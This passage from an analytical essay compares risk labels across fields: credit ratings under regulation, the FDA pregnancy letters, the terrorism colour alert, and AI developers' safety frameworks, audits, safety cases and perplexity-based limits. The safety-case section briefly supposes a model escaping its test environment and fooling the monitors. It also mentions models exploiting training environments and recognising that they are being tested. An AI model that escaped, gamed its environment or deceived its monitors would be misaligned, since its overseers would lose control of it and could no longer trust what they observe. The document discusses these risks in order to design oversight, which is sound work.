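Once the extra value exceeds 5, the agency does better by not checking. At 8, every bond is rated AAA, so the rating contains no information, but buyers still knowingly pay 107 for bonds worth 99 on average because the rating saves them 8 in regulatory costs.

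The threshold depends on how hard the bonds are to assess. If checking costs 1.5 instead of 0.5, the agency stops checking when the extra value exceeds 3. The same rule is therefore more likely to stop the agency from checking complex securities.

But a rule can also make ratings more informative. Suppose bad bonds are worth only 84 and checking costs 2.5, so that without regulation the agency would lose money by checking and would rate nothing. If regulation adds 3 to the value of a AAA-rated bond, checking earns the agency a profit of 1 per bond. Investors still wouldn't want the bonds if the agency rated everything AAA, so it starts checking. In their full model, Opp and colleagues find that regulation favouring highly rated bonds always increases the volume of those bonds but may raise or lower the information in the ratings, and that a large enough advantage makes the agency stop checking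 altogether.

### The studies of bonds and structured debt

The value of a licence is hard to measure because a better rating usually also means a safer bond. Kisgen and Strahan (2010), in *Do Regulations Based on Credit Ratings Affect a Firm's Cost of Capital?*, separated the two using a change in February 2003, when the SEC approved a fourth agency, Dominion Bond Rating Service (DBRS), for use in investment rules. Approval gave DBRS's existing ratings a new legal effect without changing the companies DBRS had rated.

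After the approval, bond yields moved in the direction of the DBRS rating. When DBRS rated a company one notch higher than the other agencies did, the company's borrowing costs fell by 0.39 percentage points, or $3.9 million a year on $1 billion of debt. The effect came mainly from companies that DBRS rated better than the other agencies did, and it was larger for bonds near the investment-grade line. This pattern fits better with DBRS ratings acting as a licence to buy bonds than with approval making investors trust DBRS more. An extra unfavourable rating doesn't permit anyone to buy, whereas greater trust should have made unfavourable ratings matter about as much as favourable ones.

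That result shows that legal force has a price, but it doesn't show that agencies lower their standards to sell it. The clearest evidence of lower standards comes from collateralised debt obligations (CDOs), which pool loans or bonds and divide the payments into slices called tranches. The AAA tranche has the first claim on the payments. The larger an agency allows this tranche to be, the more of the deal the seller can market as almost riskless.

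Griffin and Tang (2012), in *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, examined 916 CDOs and compared the AAA tranches that a leading agency approved with the sizes its main model implied. The agency frequently approved larger AAA tranches than the model implied, and by growing amounts. The deals for which the model supported the least AAA debt received the largest upward adjustments. The agency later downgraded those deals more severely than the others, which would not be expected if analysts had been correcting for strengths the model missed.

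Mortgage securities failed on a much larger scale. By mid-2009, nearly 70% of the residential mortgage securities that agencies had originally rated AAA had fallen below investment grade, according to the association of US state insurance regulators (NAIC, 2024). *Credit Rating Crisis* (2009) reports that banks, insurers and asset managers had written down about $520 billion.

### Taking the ratings out

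The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required federal regulators to remove credit ratings from their rules and use other standards of creditworthiness. Partnoy had proposed one such standard in 1999, the credit spread, which is the extra interest that investors demand on a risky bond. Spreads change constantly as investors trade, so they often move before a rating changes. But the money market rule shows that spreads can respond to regulation as well as to risk. If regulators had required funds to sell any debt whose spread passed some limit, the selling would have widened the spread further.

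The SEC continued to regulate the rating agencies after Dodd-Frank, adopting new rules for them in August 2014. In *Let the Markets Fix the Ratings Agencies*, Peirce (2014) criticised these rules as more of the intervention that had shaped the industry.

The best evidence on replacing ratings comes from insurance, where state regulators acted before Congress did. In 2009 the regulators stopped using ratings to set insurers' capital requirements for mortgage securities and hired outside firms to estimate expected losses. They also took into account how much of the loss an insurer had already recorded. For example, an insurer that valued a bond at 60 cents on the dollar might need almost no capital for it if the estimated recovery was 65 cents, even though a deep recession could reduce the recovery to 40.

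*Regulatory reform and risk-taking* (Becker and Opp, 2013) found that the new system covered expected losses but left too little capital for bad outcomes. By 2012, insurers needed $3.73 billion of capital for these securities, 81% less than the $19.36 billion under the old rules. Becker and Opp compared these securities with other kinds of bonds, which kept their old rules, and concluded that the reform had increased risk-taking.

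Much of the added risk came from old bonds that insurers chose to keep. Becker, Opp and Saidi (2020), in *Regulatory Forbearance in the U.S. Insurance Industry*, report that by 2015 mortgage securities made up 40% of insurers' high-yield assets, mostly because insurers had become less likely to sell poorly rated ones. They attribute this to the capital requirements, using a regression discontinuity design, which compares bonds just on either side of a cutoff in the rules. In the published version (2022), they add that the pattern was stronger among insurers short of money.

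Keeping a downgraded bond can be sensible, because a rating-based rule can force many insurers to sell the same bonds in the middle of a crisis, when prices are lowest. *Rethinking the Use of Credit Ratings in Capital Regulations* (Hanley and Nikolova, 2021) found that after the reform insurers were less likely to sell distressed mortgage securities or raise outside money. But it also found that insurers could buy more low-rated mortgage securities while holding significantly less capital against them. The reform kept the gate but replaced a flawed label with a measure that was easier to pass.

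Insurance regulators still use ratings for many other bonds, and some of those ratings now come in private letters that the public never sees. Proposed changes include a more structured regime for these letters, according to Insurance Business' *Global capital revamp puts complex assets and FundedRe in regulators' sights*. The International Center for Law & Economics (2026) warns against overreacting, because it found that insurers with more private debt are not financially weaker than their peers. This finding is somewhat reassuring about the insurers, but it doesn't show that the private ratings are accurate.

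### Who pays the agency

Partnoy acknowledges that numerous studies found a high correlation between credit ratings and default. One that he cites, covering 1900 to 1943, found that 10% of bonds with Moody's top rating defaulted, compared with more than 40% of those rated Ba, just below investment grade. But ratings had no legal force for most of that period. Partnoy also argues that agencies maintain the correlation by downgrading borrowers after their troubles become public.

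Ratings can also rank bonds correctly while every grade becomes riskier. If an agency lowered all its standards by the same amount, AAA bonds would still default less often than BBB bonds. An investor comparing two bonds would notice little, but a regulator who had set capital requirements for the old AAA would be assuming a lower default risk than AAA bonds now carried.

A stronger objection is that issuers pay for their own ratings and can take their business elsewhere, which gives an agency a reason to please them with or without regulation. Coffee (2011), in *Ratings Reform*, regards this as the root of the problem. The history doesn't settle whether fees or regulation caused the problem, because by Partnoy's own account agencies began charging issuers at about the time regulators wrote ratings into the rules.

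Griffin and Tang's results fit either explanation, but other evidence suggests that competition for clients mattered. *Rating Shopping or Catering?* found that Moody's and S&P often disagreed about the risks in a CDO but typically approved identical AAA tranches. Tranches that both had rated AAA were also more likely to default than those rated by only one. If issuers had simply picked the more generous agency, tranches with a second AAA should have been less likely to default. It seems more likely that each agency adjusted its results to match the other's.

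The two explanations may work together. The fee gives an agency a reason to inflate ratings, and the licence lets it keep selling them to investors who know they are inflated. But if investors trust the ratings blindly, the fee alone is enough to explain the inflation. The evidence that legal force makes a rating valuable is therefore stronger than the evidence that legal force caused the inflation before 2008.

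If the fees are the main problem, removing ratings from regulation may be the wrong remedy. In a model by Efing (2013), society gains most when regulators keep rating-based capital requirements and discipline the agencies.

### What differs for AI

A rating agency judges other companies' bonds and normally earns its income from more than one client, whereas an AI developer usually judges its own model. The developer can grant itself a licence under its own safety framework instead of buying one from an agency. This makes the conflict of interest more direct, whether or not outside raters could reduce it. A developer may also know far more about its model than an agency knows about a borrower, and may be liable if the model causes harm.

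AI labels are also much harder to check against results than credit ratings. The bond studies had hundreds or thousands of securities, market prices, and a record of defaults and downgrades. An AI model has no market price for its risk of causing a catastrophe, and there have been few severe failures. Good safeguards make checking even harder, because they may prevent harm that a model is capable of causing.

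Suppose a label indicates that a model has at most a 1% chance of causing a severe incident, but the true chance is 5%. If ten models receive the label and their risks are independent, there is a 60% chance that none causes an incident, compared with 90% if the true risk were 1%. Ten models without an incident are therefore weak evidence that the label is accurate. With 1,000 bonds, the same two levels of risk would lead to about 50 defaults or about 10, so the error would be easy to detect.

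## How people read graded risk warnings

Even an accurate risk label can mislead people who misunderstand its levels. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had this problem with the letters A, B, C, D and X, which described the risks of taking a prescription drug during pregnancy. It introduced the letters in 1979 and began removing them in 2015.

### What the pregnancy letters meant

The definitions appear in the FDA's *Content and Format of Labeling for Human Prescription Drug and Biological Products* (2008), which proposed abolishing the letters.

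| Letter | Evidence about harm to the fetus | Judgment about benefit |
|---|---|---|
| A | Good studies in pregnant women found no risk | None |
| B | Animal studies found no harm and there were no good human studies, or animal studies found harm but good human studies did not | None |
| C | Animal studies found harm and there were no good human studies | The benefit may justify the risk |
| C | No animal studies and no good human studies | None |
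| D | Evidence of risk in humans | The benefit may justify the risk |
| X | Evidence of harm in animals or humans | The risk clearly outweighs any benefit |

A drug could get a C for pregnancy risk either because it had harmed animal fetuses or because nobody had tested it, but someone who saw only the letters would naturally assume that risk rose steadily from A to X. An untested drug could keep its C even after a study found that it harmed animal fetuses. C was one of the least informative ratings and also the most common, covering more than 60% of the products with a letter.

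The text beside the letter did explain which kind of C a drug was. For an untested drug, it stated that nobody had done animal studies, and for a drug that had harmed animals, it named the species and the dose.

The letters D and X reflected a drug's benefit as well as its risk. Suppose two drugs each cause a serious birth defect in 5% of exposed pregnancies. If one prevents life-threatening seizures and the other treats mild acne, the first could be a D and the second an X.

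That may be reasonable for a doctor deciding whether to prescribe a drug. But about half of pregnancies are unplanned, so many women take a drug before they know they are pregnant. They need to know how likely the fetus is to have been harmed, which doesn't depend on the drug's benefit. Speakers at a 1997 FDA hearing pointed out that the labelling rarely addressed such cases, even though some women were deciding whether to end a pregnancy.

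*Evaluation of Drug Labels Following the 2015 Pregnancy and Lactation Labeling Rule* describes the letters as conveying the type and amount of data, and clinicians as misinterpreting them as grades of risk. This is a little unfair to the clinicians, because the letters did partly track risk and nothing about an alphabetical scale suggests that its middle level often means "unknown".

### How doctors and patients responded

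In 2009 a research firm working for the FDA interviewed 54 health care providers about prescribing for pregnant and breastfeeding women with chronic conditions. The FDA's *Content and Format of Labeling for Human Prescription Drug and Biological Products* (2014), the final rule that abolished the pregnancy risk letters, reports that many of these providers relied on a drug's letter and almost ignored the rest of the labelling. They often looked the letter up in a secondary source, where they might not see the text explaining what a C meant. The sample is too small to show how common this was, but the FDA had heard similar accounts from experts and focus groups.

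MDedge's *The effect of removing pregnancy drug category labeling* (2018) reports a randomised survey that tested whether the letters affected decisions. The 162 respondents read descriptions of patients and drugs and estimated how likely they were to prescribe each drug. Some saw the letter and others saw the same information without it. Those who saw the letter were more willing to prescribe drugs in all four categories tested, A to D. The difference was statistically significant for B drugs and, in a multivariate analysis, for C drugs.

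Surprisingly, a C made people more willing to prescribe, even though it meant either harm in animals or no studies at all. Perhaps respondents took any letter other than X as official permission. The survey used a convenience sample and hypothetical patients, and we can't tell from it which group made the better decisions. But it shows that a label can change what trained readers do even when they have the underlying information.

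Replacing a label with text doesn't guarantee that readers will reach the right conclusion. *Drug labeling and risk perceptions of teratogenicity* (Pole, 2000) reported an experiment in which 240 Canadians, including pregnant women, their partners and health workers, compared four descriptions of a nausea drug known to be safe in pregnancy. The descriptions differed in how much they used words such as "malformations" and "abnormalities". Sixty percent thought the four were about equally risky, and the others tended to see more risk where the wording was less reassuring. None of the descriptions convinced expectant parents that the drug was safe, and even the health professionals rated it unsafe.

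In Australia, which has its own letter system, the text was sometimes a worse guide than the letter. According to *Medications and pregnancy*, a study of community pharmacists, 63% of the official product texts for category A drugs contradicted the rating. For example, doxylamine is in category A, the safest, but its product text advised against using it during pregnancy. The study also cites a survey in which more than 95% of obstetric practitioners disagreed with the product texts' advice on pregnancy.

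### Why the FDA chose written summaries

The FDA at first planned to replace the letters with standard phrases. Under its 2008 proposal, when human data were too limited for a firm conclusion, a label would describe the likelihood of increased risk as "low", "moderate" or "high". Animal findings would get similar ratings.

Ten public comments strongly opposed using these words for limited human data, and one supported it. Some critics argued that the words would repeat the letters' main fault by grouping drugs with very different kinds and amounts of evidence. The FDA agreed that the terms were subjective and dropped them. The agency's *questions and answers pregnancy and lactation labeling rule* explains that standardised risk statements had the same limitations as the letters.

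The agency already had some evidence of this. In 2000 it showed six standard statements to focus groups of obstetricians and nurse-midwives. The participants found phrases such as "may increase the risk" too vague to be useful, and thought statements meant to express different degrees of risk overlapped. An advisory committee had generally agreed in 1999 that numbers were more informative than words like "high" and "low". Some members also wanted confidence intervals, so that readers could see how much data each number was based on.

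The FDA tested several other category systems on drugs whose risks were known and concluded that none separated the drugs reliably. The American College of Obstetricians and Gynecologists and the Teratology Society, whose members study birth defects, also wanted to abandon categories, according to the Embryo Project Encyclopedia's *The Food and Drug Administration’s Pregnancy and Lactation Labeling Rule (2014)*.

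But many people who used the letters liked them. Eleven comments on the proposal specifically supported removing them, while 16 asked the FDA to keep them or create another standard scheme. Many of the 16 wanted both the letters and the new summaries, which would have given readers a quick answer and the evidence. The FDA refused, presumably because doctors who had ignored the old text could ignore the new text too if the letters stayed.

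The final rule took effect on 30 June 2015. The new summaries give the background rates of major birth defects and miscarriage, which occur even without the drug. They present human evidence before animal evidence and disclose when there are no human data, which a category C rating could conceal. If human studies show an increased risk, the summary must, where possible, compare it with the risk for women who have the same disease but did not take the drug. Without that comparison, a reader might blame the drug for harm caused by the disease.

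When the FDA abolished the graded scale, it kept a yes-or-no warning for the most dangerous cases. If the evidence supports telling pregnant women not to take a drug at all, the summary must begin with that warning.

The rule requires full summaries only for drugs approved since 30 June 2001. Manufacturers of older drugs had three years to remove the letter but did not have to write a summary in the new format. Doctors who prescribed those drugs therefore lost the letter and did not necessarily get better information in its place.

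### Whether the summaries work better

The FDA estimated that the rule would cost $67 million to $78 million over ten years. It had good evidence that people misread the letters, but it could not quantify the rule's benefits because it had no information about how the summaries would affect the decisions of prescribers or patients.

Early feedback on the summaries was discouraging. *Essential Reads*, a review by Massachusetts General Hospital's Center for Women's Mental Health, describes a 2020 study that surveyed 1,500 allergists and immunologists. Only 46% of those who replied knew that summaries had replaced the letters. After reading an example, 68% thought it was too long, and 95% said they would continue to use the letters.

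Only 184 people, or 12%, completed the survey, so these percentages may not represent allergists in general. According to FDA slides on the survey, respondents prescribed for an average of two pregnant women a month. Obstetricians might be more familiar with the new format, but doctors who rarely treat pregnant women may have the greatest need for labelling they can understand quickly.

The summaries are also limited by a lack of evidence. The MGH Center for Women's Mental Health reports that fewer than 20% of new product labels contained human data on pregnancy and breastfeeding. Doctors therefore usually have to read a longer text to learn that the risk in humans is unknown. The randomised survey suggests that some doctors will respond by not prescribing. MDedge quotes a warning that this could reduce access to medicines, which may be dangerous if a pregnant woman's illness goes untreated.

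*Prescribed medicines among pregnant women attending health facilities in Eritrea* (2026) gives some support to the FDA's decision. It compared drugs' old letters with classifications based on the new summaries and found moderate agreement. Many C drugs were classified as safe after a detailed reading. This confirms that the letters left out important differences, but the researchers had time to study each summary, so it doesn't show what a busy doctor would conclude from one.

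It may be better to combine a simple label with an explanation. Embryotox, a German online portal, colour-codes drugs and provides a fact sheet on each. In *Use of the Online Portal "Embryotox" in Routine Health Care* (2026), about two-thirds of 14,562 users reported that a fact sheet had changed their view of a drug's risk. Green means that a drug is recommended for particular conditions. Among users who read about a green-labelled drug, 58% rated its risk lower than before and about 9% rated it higher.

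The results for red labels, which mark drugs known to harm the fetus, are harder to interpret. Of 188 users who read about a red-labelled drug, 43% raised their estimate of the risk, 31% didn't change it and 26% lowered it. Some of those who lowered it may have misunderstood the warning, but others may have started out believing the drug almost always caused harm, in which case they were right to lower their estimate. The study had no comparison group that saw only the colour or only the text, so it can't separate their effects.

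### The terrorism alert that stayed on yellow

The US government's colour-coded terrorism alert, which ran from 2002 to 2011, had five levels: green (low), blue (guarded), yellow (elevated), orange (high) and red (severe). Officials changed the level 16 times according to Security Magazine, or 17 according to the Heritage Foundation's *National Terrorism Threat Level*, but never lowered it below yellow.

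The public therefore had nothing calmer to compare yellow with. *Homeland Security Advisory System* (February 2009), a Department of Homeland Security web page, listed the national level as yellow, or "elevated", while reporting "no credible information warning of an imminent, specific threat". Flights were at orange. The department was displaying the same two colours in December 2010, and by then "elevated" had come to describe normal conditions.

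A government task force reviewed the system in 2009 and found indifference at best and "a disturbing lack of public confidence" at worst. Its members disagreed about whether to keep the colours. Half of them still considered colour-coded alerts clear, powerful and easy to understand, according to the part of the report published by Security Debrief. The Christian Science Monitor's *Terror probe* reports that the task force recommended making blue the new baseline. That would have left more room for a warning to stand out, but blue could also have lost its meaning if officials had kept the alert level there for years.

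The Heritage Foundation argues that constant yellow and orange alerts desensitised the public. That is plausible, but some critics suspected the Bush administration of using the alerts for political purposes. This suspicion could have damaged confidence in the alerts even if the level had changed more often.

The security technologist Bruce Schneier blamed the lack of instructions. In *Modifying the Color-Coded Threat Alert System* (2003), he compares the colours with DEFCON, the US military's five-level alert scale. Military units have specific tasks whenever the DEFCON level changes, but the colour alert left people to worry, or to follow advice about buying plastic sheeting and duct tape. The department later listed guidance for federal agencies on its website, but for most citizens a change from yellow to orange still didn't call for any particular action.

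This is a reason to attach consequences to AI labels. If a High rating requires monitoring and restricted access, it at least has a definite meaning for the developer's staff. OpenAI's old "medium" rating was more like yellow, because it required no extra safeguards.

The alert also shows that a label can become uninformative even when it isn't used as a gate. A security official probably has a reason to keep the alert up, because lowering it just before an attack would badly damage the official's reputation, while leaving it at yellow has almost no downside. A gate can instead give an AI company a reason to keep a rating down.

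### How to test an AI label

Readers may misread AI risk labels the way doctors misread the pregnancy letters. Like a C, a High rating can reflect either evidence of danger or uncertainty about it. Doctors often overlooked the text that explained the difference, despite their medical training and professional duty to get it right. A customer or journalist reading about an AI model has less reason to look up the definition.

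Researchers could test this by adapting the survey of prescribers. Business customers, journalists and legislative staff would read about the same model, with the same test results and safeguards, but in four randomly assigned versions:

- no risk label
- the label "High" alone
- "High" with the developer's definition
- "High" with the definition and a sentence explaining that the developer could not rule the level out.

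Participants would answer some questions that have correct answers, such as whether the developer has found that the model has the capability, and whether the label describes the model before or after safeguards. They would also estimate the chance that the released product will cause serious harm within a year. Nobody knows the true figure, but researchers could measure how much the label changes the estimates and compare the estimates with the developer's view of the residual risk.

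The study would need to be fairly large. Suppose 50% of people who see only the definition correctly answer whether the developer has found the capability, and the extra sentence raises this to 60%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need about 385 people per group, or 1,540 across four groups. With 81 people per group, about what the prescriber survey had if it split its respondents evenly, the chance would be about 25%.

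Participants should also make a decision, such as whether to let their staff use the model, because the prescriber survey found that a label can affect choices even when it adds little information. In another task, they could choose the safer of two products, one rated Critical with strong safeguards and the other rated High with weaker ones. To test the effect of repetition, researchers could show some participants a single High announcement and others ten in a row, then check whether the second group still notices when the last announcement describes a much more capable model. A similar comparison could test whether readers notice when a developer raises its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low".

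## Other ways to assign a label or act on it

Clearer wording might help people understand a risk label, but a developer would still have a reason to influence the label if release depended on it. Other designs change who assigns the label or what it triggers, or base the release decision on something else.

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, observe that AI companies had set limits on what their models could do but had not stated how much risk they would accept. A risk threshold defines the acceptable level directly, as a likelihood and severity of harm. In US aviation, for example, the chance of a failure that prevents continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. Some industries use two thresholds. Risk above the upper one is unacceptable, and operators must keep reducing risk that falls between the two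 until the cost of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

Koessler and colleagues give five reasons for using risk thresholds in AI. Risk thresholds focus on harm to society, whereas a capability threshold may single out a harmless skill. They put different dangers, such as cyberattacks and pathogens, on one scale, so a company can divide its safety budget consistently between them. They make it harder to ignore a risk estimate, and harder to decide what is acceptable after seeing the result. Finally, a regulator can set only the limit and let companies find better or cheaper ways to meet it.

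The main argument against them is that nobody can yet estimate these risks reliably. There have been few incidents to learn from, and the relevant information is split between companies, which know what their models can do, and governments, which have the intelligence on possible attackers. A general-purpose model also has many effects, so a rule must specify which ones to include. Regulators would have to make difficult moral judgments, such as how much to value a human life, and companies would have a reason to produce low estimates.

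An invented example shows how these uncertainties affect a capability threshold. Suppose society will accept one extra successful biological attack per 1,000 years because of a model, ten groups attempt an attack each year, and safeguards keep 99% of them from getting the model's help. The model may then raise a helped group's chance of success by up to 1 percentage point. If there are really 100 groups and safeguards keep only 90% of them from getting help, the limit falls to 0.01 percentage points.

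Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend that companies use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, and rely mainly on capability thresholds for decisions. For now, they think a risk threshold should "only inform, but not determine" both the capability thresholds and the decisions. Crossing a risk threshold might require a company to notify its board or a regulator, or to run more tests. They prefer capability thresholds on the assumption that test results are much less uncertain than risk estimates. That assumption is weaker now that Anthropic has had difficulty ruling out that a model could work as an automated researcher.

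### Should a threshold decide?

The best argument for letting a threshold determine whether a model launches, rather than only inform the decision, is that it leaves less room for motivated reasoning. The Federation of American Scientists' *Scaling AI Safely*, a review of the first OpenAI and Anthropic frameworks, described their commitments as "costly signals" of seriousness. It called for more precise thresholds because reasonable people could disagree about what counts as "meaningfully improved assistance".

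The best objection to a binding rule is that it can move motivated reasoning from the decision to the measurement, where outsiders have more trouble seeing it. Koessler and colleagues warn that companies can exploit uncertain methods to get the estimates they want, "with an added veneer of plausibility". A company that openly accepts a risk has to defend that choice, while one that underestimates the risk can claim that it only followed the rule.

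Both arguments are sound, and which matters more depends on how good the test is. A binding rule makes sense when the test is reliable and hard to manipulate. When the test is weak, a threshold may work better if it triggers a step so undemanding that nobody has much reason to avoid it.

### Alert thresholds at Google DeepMind

A risk label can also lead to more testing. Google DeepMind defines Critical Capability Levels (CCLs), at which, without safeguards, a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. It also sets lower alert thresholds, which, according to its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), should flag a model that may reach a CCL before the next full assessment.

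The earlier invented test has a capability threshold of 60. If models gain 2 points a month and the company does a full assessment every six months, it needs an alert threshold of 48. If the rate of progress doubles, a model at 48 could reach 60 in three months, so the company must either test twice as often or lower the alert threshold to 36. Google DeepMind's framework allows both responses.

The buffer also reduces errors from noise. A model with a true score of 62 had a 34.5% chance of scoring below 60 on one test, but it has only a 0.3% chance of scoring below 48. However, 92% of models with a true score of 55 would also trigger the alert. That would be a serious problem if the alert blocked release, but it only leads to a closer look.

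Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, a reasoning model that Google released in August 2025, reached the alert threshold for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Under the current framework, Google would assess how close such a model was to the CCL and analyse the risk, with outside experts if needed. It would then form a response plan, usually centred on safeguards. Google can therefore report a warning without claiming that the model has reached the CCL. OpenAI blurred this distinction when it applied its High label as a precaution.

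However, if Google judges the model's risks acceptable and its capabilities still far from the CCL, the plan may change the alert threshold. Google DeepMind (2024) originally described a simpler rule, in which the company would apply a mitigation plan when a model passed the early warning tests. As with other revisions, outsiders can't tell whether such a change fixes an uninformative test or prevents a valid warning unless the company publishes the old and new thresholds and its reasons.

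In April 2026 Google added Tracked Capability Levels, which cover "significant" harm, a step below the "severe" harm of a CCL. A model that reaches one of these lower levels needs an assessment of its residual risk, whereas OpenAI's old "medium" level had no consequences. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review by a GovAI staff member, welcomes the addition but finds the definitions vague. For weapons, the two levels differ only in the words "significant" and "severe", which the framework doesn't clearly distinguish. The review also criticises the framework for not specifying who can block a deployment or when outside experts must take part.

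### Audits and embedded evaluators

Outside review addresses the problem of developers assessing their own models. Illinois's SB 315 and California's auditor registry bring audits into state law, and Anthropic and OpenAI pledged in 2026 to accept embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company. A legal duty can ensure that an audit happens, a registry can help identify qualified auditors, and embedded evaluators can have access to information that a company would not publish.

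An outside auditor who checks only whether a company followed its own framework could approve a weak framework, as long as the company followed it perfectly. An auditor who examines the label itself must also judge the tests, the elicitation and the rule for combining results. In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, an auditor checking compliance would have had to interpret an ambiguous table, while one examining the label could also have tested whether the model had long-range autonomy.

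An outside body could also assign the label. That would take the decision away from the company with the most direct interest in it, but the history of credit ratings shows that outsiders can have conflicts of interest too, especially if the company being rated chooses and pays them. A regulator could instead appoint the evaluators or fund them through a levy on all developers, though they would still depend on each developer for access to its model.

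Koessler and colleagues suggest dividing a risk estimate among several assessors as another protection. For a biological attack, one might estimate how much a model helps with acquiring materials and another how much it helps with releasing the weapon. An assessor who sees only one stage can't easily adjust their estimate to reach a desired total. But a bias that all the assessors share still compounds. If the overall risk is the product of five probabilities and each assessor's estimate is 10% too low, the result is 41% too low.

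Outside access doesn't guarantee that the public will learn more. METR's report on AI research at Anthropic exists in redacted and unredacted versions. Nathan Calvin of Encode, cited in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, suspects that the unredacted version contains non-public measurements of Anthropic's training progress, though he says he has no inside information. Mowshowitz thinks that securities law may have prevented Anthropic from releasing such figures after it went public, at least until its quiet period ended on 14 December. An embedded evaluator may therefore know that a label is misleading without being free to explain why. The public could still learn something if evaluators had the right to publish their conclusions, including any disagreement with the company, even when they had to withhold the evidence.

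### Safety cases

A safety case is a written argument, supported by evidence, that a particular activity is safe enough. Developers can write one for a deployment, as Google DeepMind's framework requires when a model reaches a CCL, or for a training run. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star", because AI developers can't yet make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

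Suppose a developer argues that a training run is safe because the model has a 1% chance of escaping its test environment, and monitors would catch 90% of escapes in time. If these estimates are correct and independent, the chance of an undetected escape is 0.1%. But if a model that can escape can also fool the monitors, the chance could be close to 1%. A reviewer who sees this argument can ask for a test of the independence assumption. With only a label, the reviewer might not know that the conclusion depended on it.

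OpenAI's guidelines call for penalising models that exploit their training environments, repeatedly testing the sandboxes for gaps, and keeping tamper-proof records of what agents do, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. Under the guidelines, developers should also track whether models recognise that they are in a test, and set thresholds at which such recognition would block further work. A safety case can therefore contain its own gates, and it doesn't remove the incentive to shape a measurement.

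The guidelines give more detail about who can stop a run than OpenAI's public standard for Critical did. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a Chinese news report, says that several senior managers, including the head or vice president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, should review the safety case, and that each should be able to veto the run. Managers responsible for the run would also be accountable for the safety case and for the response to any incident, and both would count towards their performance reviews. The run should pause automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time, whereas in August OpenAI had expected staff to decide whether to pause it.

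Giving several managers a veto offers more protection than giving it to one, but the added protection is smaller if they all depend on the same briefing and face the same launch date. Performance reviews could encourage careful work, but they could also give a manager a reason to play down an incident.

A safety case suits decisions for which a single label works poorly. For example, Astra and GPT-6 Cyber are both labelled Critical, but a safety case for each could include the reasons for giving different users different access. But customers and journalists are unlikely to read a long technical argument, and few outsiders could evaluate it. OpenAI's guidelines also apply only to reinforcement learning, so they don't establish that a model is safe to deploy.

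### Shared limits based on perplexity

A company that follows any of these procedures may fall behind a less careful competitor. OpenAI's clause on rivals lets the company lower its safeguards in response, whereas a shared limit would hold all developers to the same standard. The Federation of American Scientists argued for common rules by comparing AI with climate change, where the danger comes from everyone's combined emissions and promises by individual companies are a poor remedy.

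On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers agree on limits, based partly on perplexity, and not cross them until they could understand and monitor their models better. One possible milestone was a successor to the monitors that read a model's chain of thought. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, backed the proposal, according to Reuters' *OpenAI backs common AI development limits with ‘perplexity’ as key safety metric*. On 30 November, OpenAI also endorsed limits based partly on perplexity and proposed that the conditions for passing the first one focus on whether people can monitor the models.

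To calculate log-perplexity, a developer gives a model a text it hasn't seen and records the probability it assigns to each token that actually comes next. For a text of *N* tokens, where *p*ᵢ is the probability of the *i*th token,

log-perplexity = −(log *p*₁ + log *p*₂ + … + log *p*ₙ) / *N*, with *n* = *N*

A lower score means better predictions. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* gives scores of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. At about 0.76, OpenAI's models began to solve long-standing mathematical problems consistently. Pachocki expects more transformative capabilities between 0.70 and 0.68. If the scores use natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability (the geometric mean) assigned to the correct token is 37% at 0.99, 47% at 0.76 and about 50% between 0.70 and 0.68.

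Unlike a capability test, perplexity doesn't require anyone to guess which dangerous skill will appear next. It also reflects more efficient training, which the EU's compute threshold doesn't capture. But it measures only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, so it misses the gains from step-by-step reasoning.

Mowshowitz points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar scores in OpenAI's figures, although they came out almost three years apart and the later model could do far more. A limit based on perplexity alone would have treated them as nearly equal. A developer could also stop just short of a limit and keep improving the model through reinforcement learning. Adding other evaluations would help, but it would bring back the choices about tests, elicitation and aggregation that make capability labels easy to shape.

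Scores are hard to compare between companies partly because their models divide text into tokens differently. David Manheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...*, notes that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their perplexity per token. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well overall, but one divides it into 250 tokens and the other into 325. If the first scores 0.76, the second scores 0.58 and would appear to have passed Pachocki's 0.68 without being any better.

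Measuring predictions per byte of text instead of per token would fix that problem. Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, suggested this when he published a score of 0.819 for MAI-2 Base, close to that of the base model for GPT-5.6 Sol. Microsoft could compare the two directly because it used the same tokenizer as OpenAI and had access to OpenAI's test set, a private collection of OpenAI's code. Other developers would need a common test set. If it were public, they could train on it, and if it stayed private, someone they all trusted would have to run the test.

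The limit would also need a precise measurement, because Pachocki's range for new capabilities is only 0.02 wide. Mint's *What is perplexity metric* reports that he also expects small improvements to produce larger jumps in capability as models approach the unknown minimum score. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI has acknowledged that it has little test data.

Pachocki proposed neither a first limit nor a date, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. InfoCom reports that the 30 November proposal also left enforcement and the role of governments open. Without enforcement, a shared limit would depend on competitors keeping a promise that becomes harder to keep as their models approach the limit. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) had called in September, on OpenAI's behalf, for mandatory national rules based on capability. Such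 rules could bind American developers, but a limit that also covered foreign developers would need an international agreement.

### The designs compared

| Design | Who assigns the result | What it triggers | What the public sees | How someone could shape it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alert threshold | The developer | A closer assessment and a response plan | A warning, if the developer publishes it | Move the threshold or judge the model to be far from the CCL |
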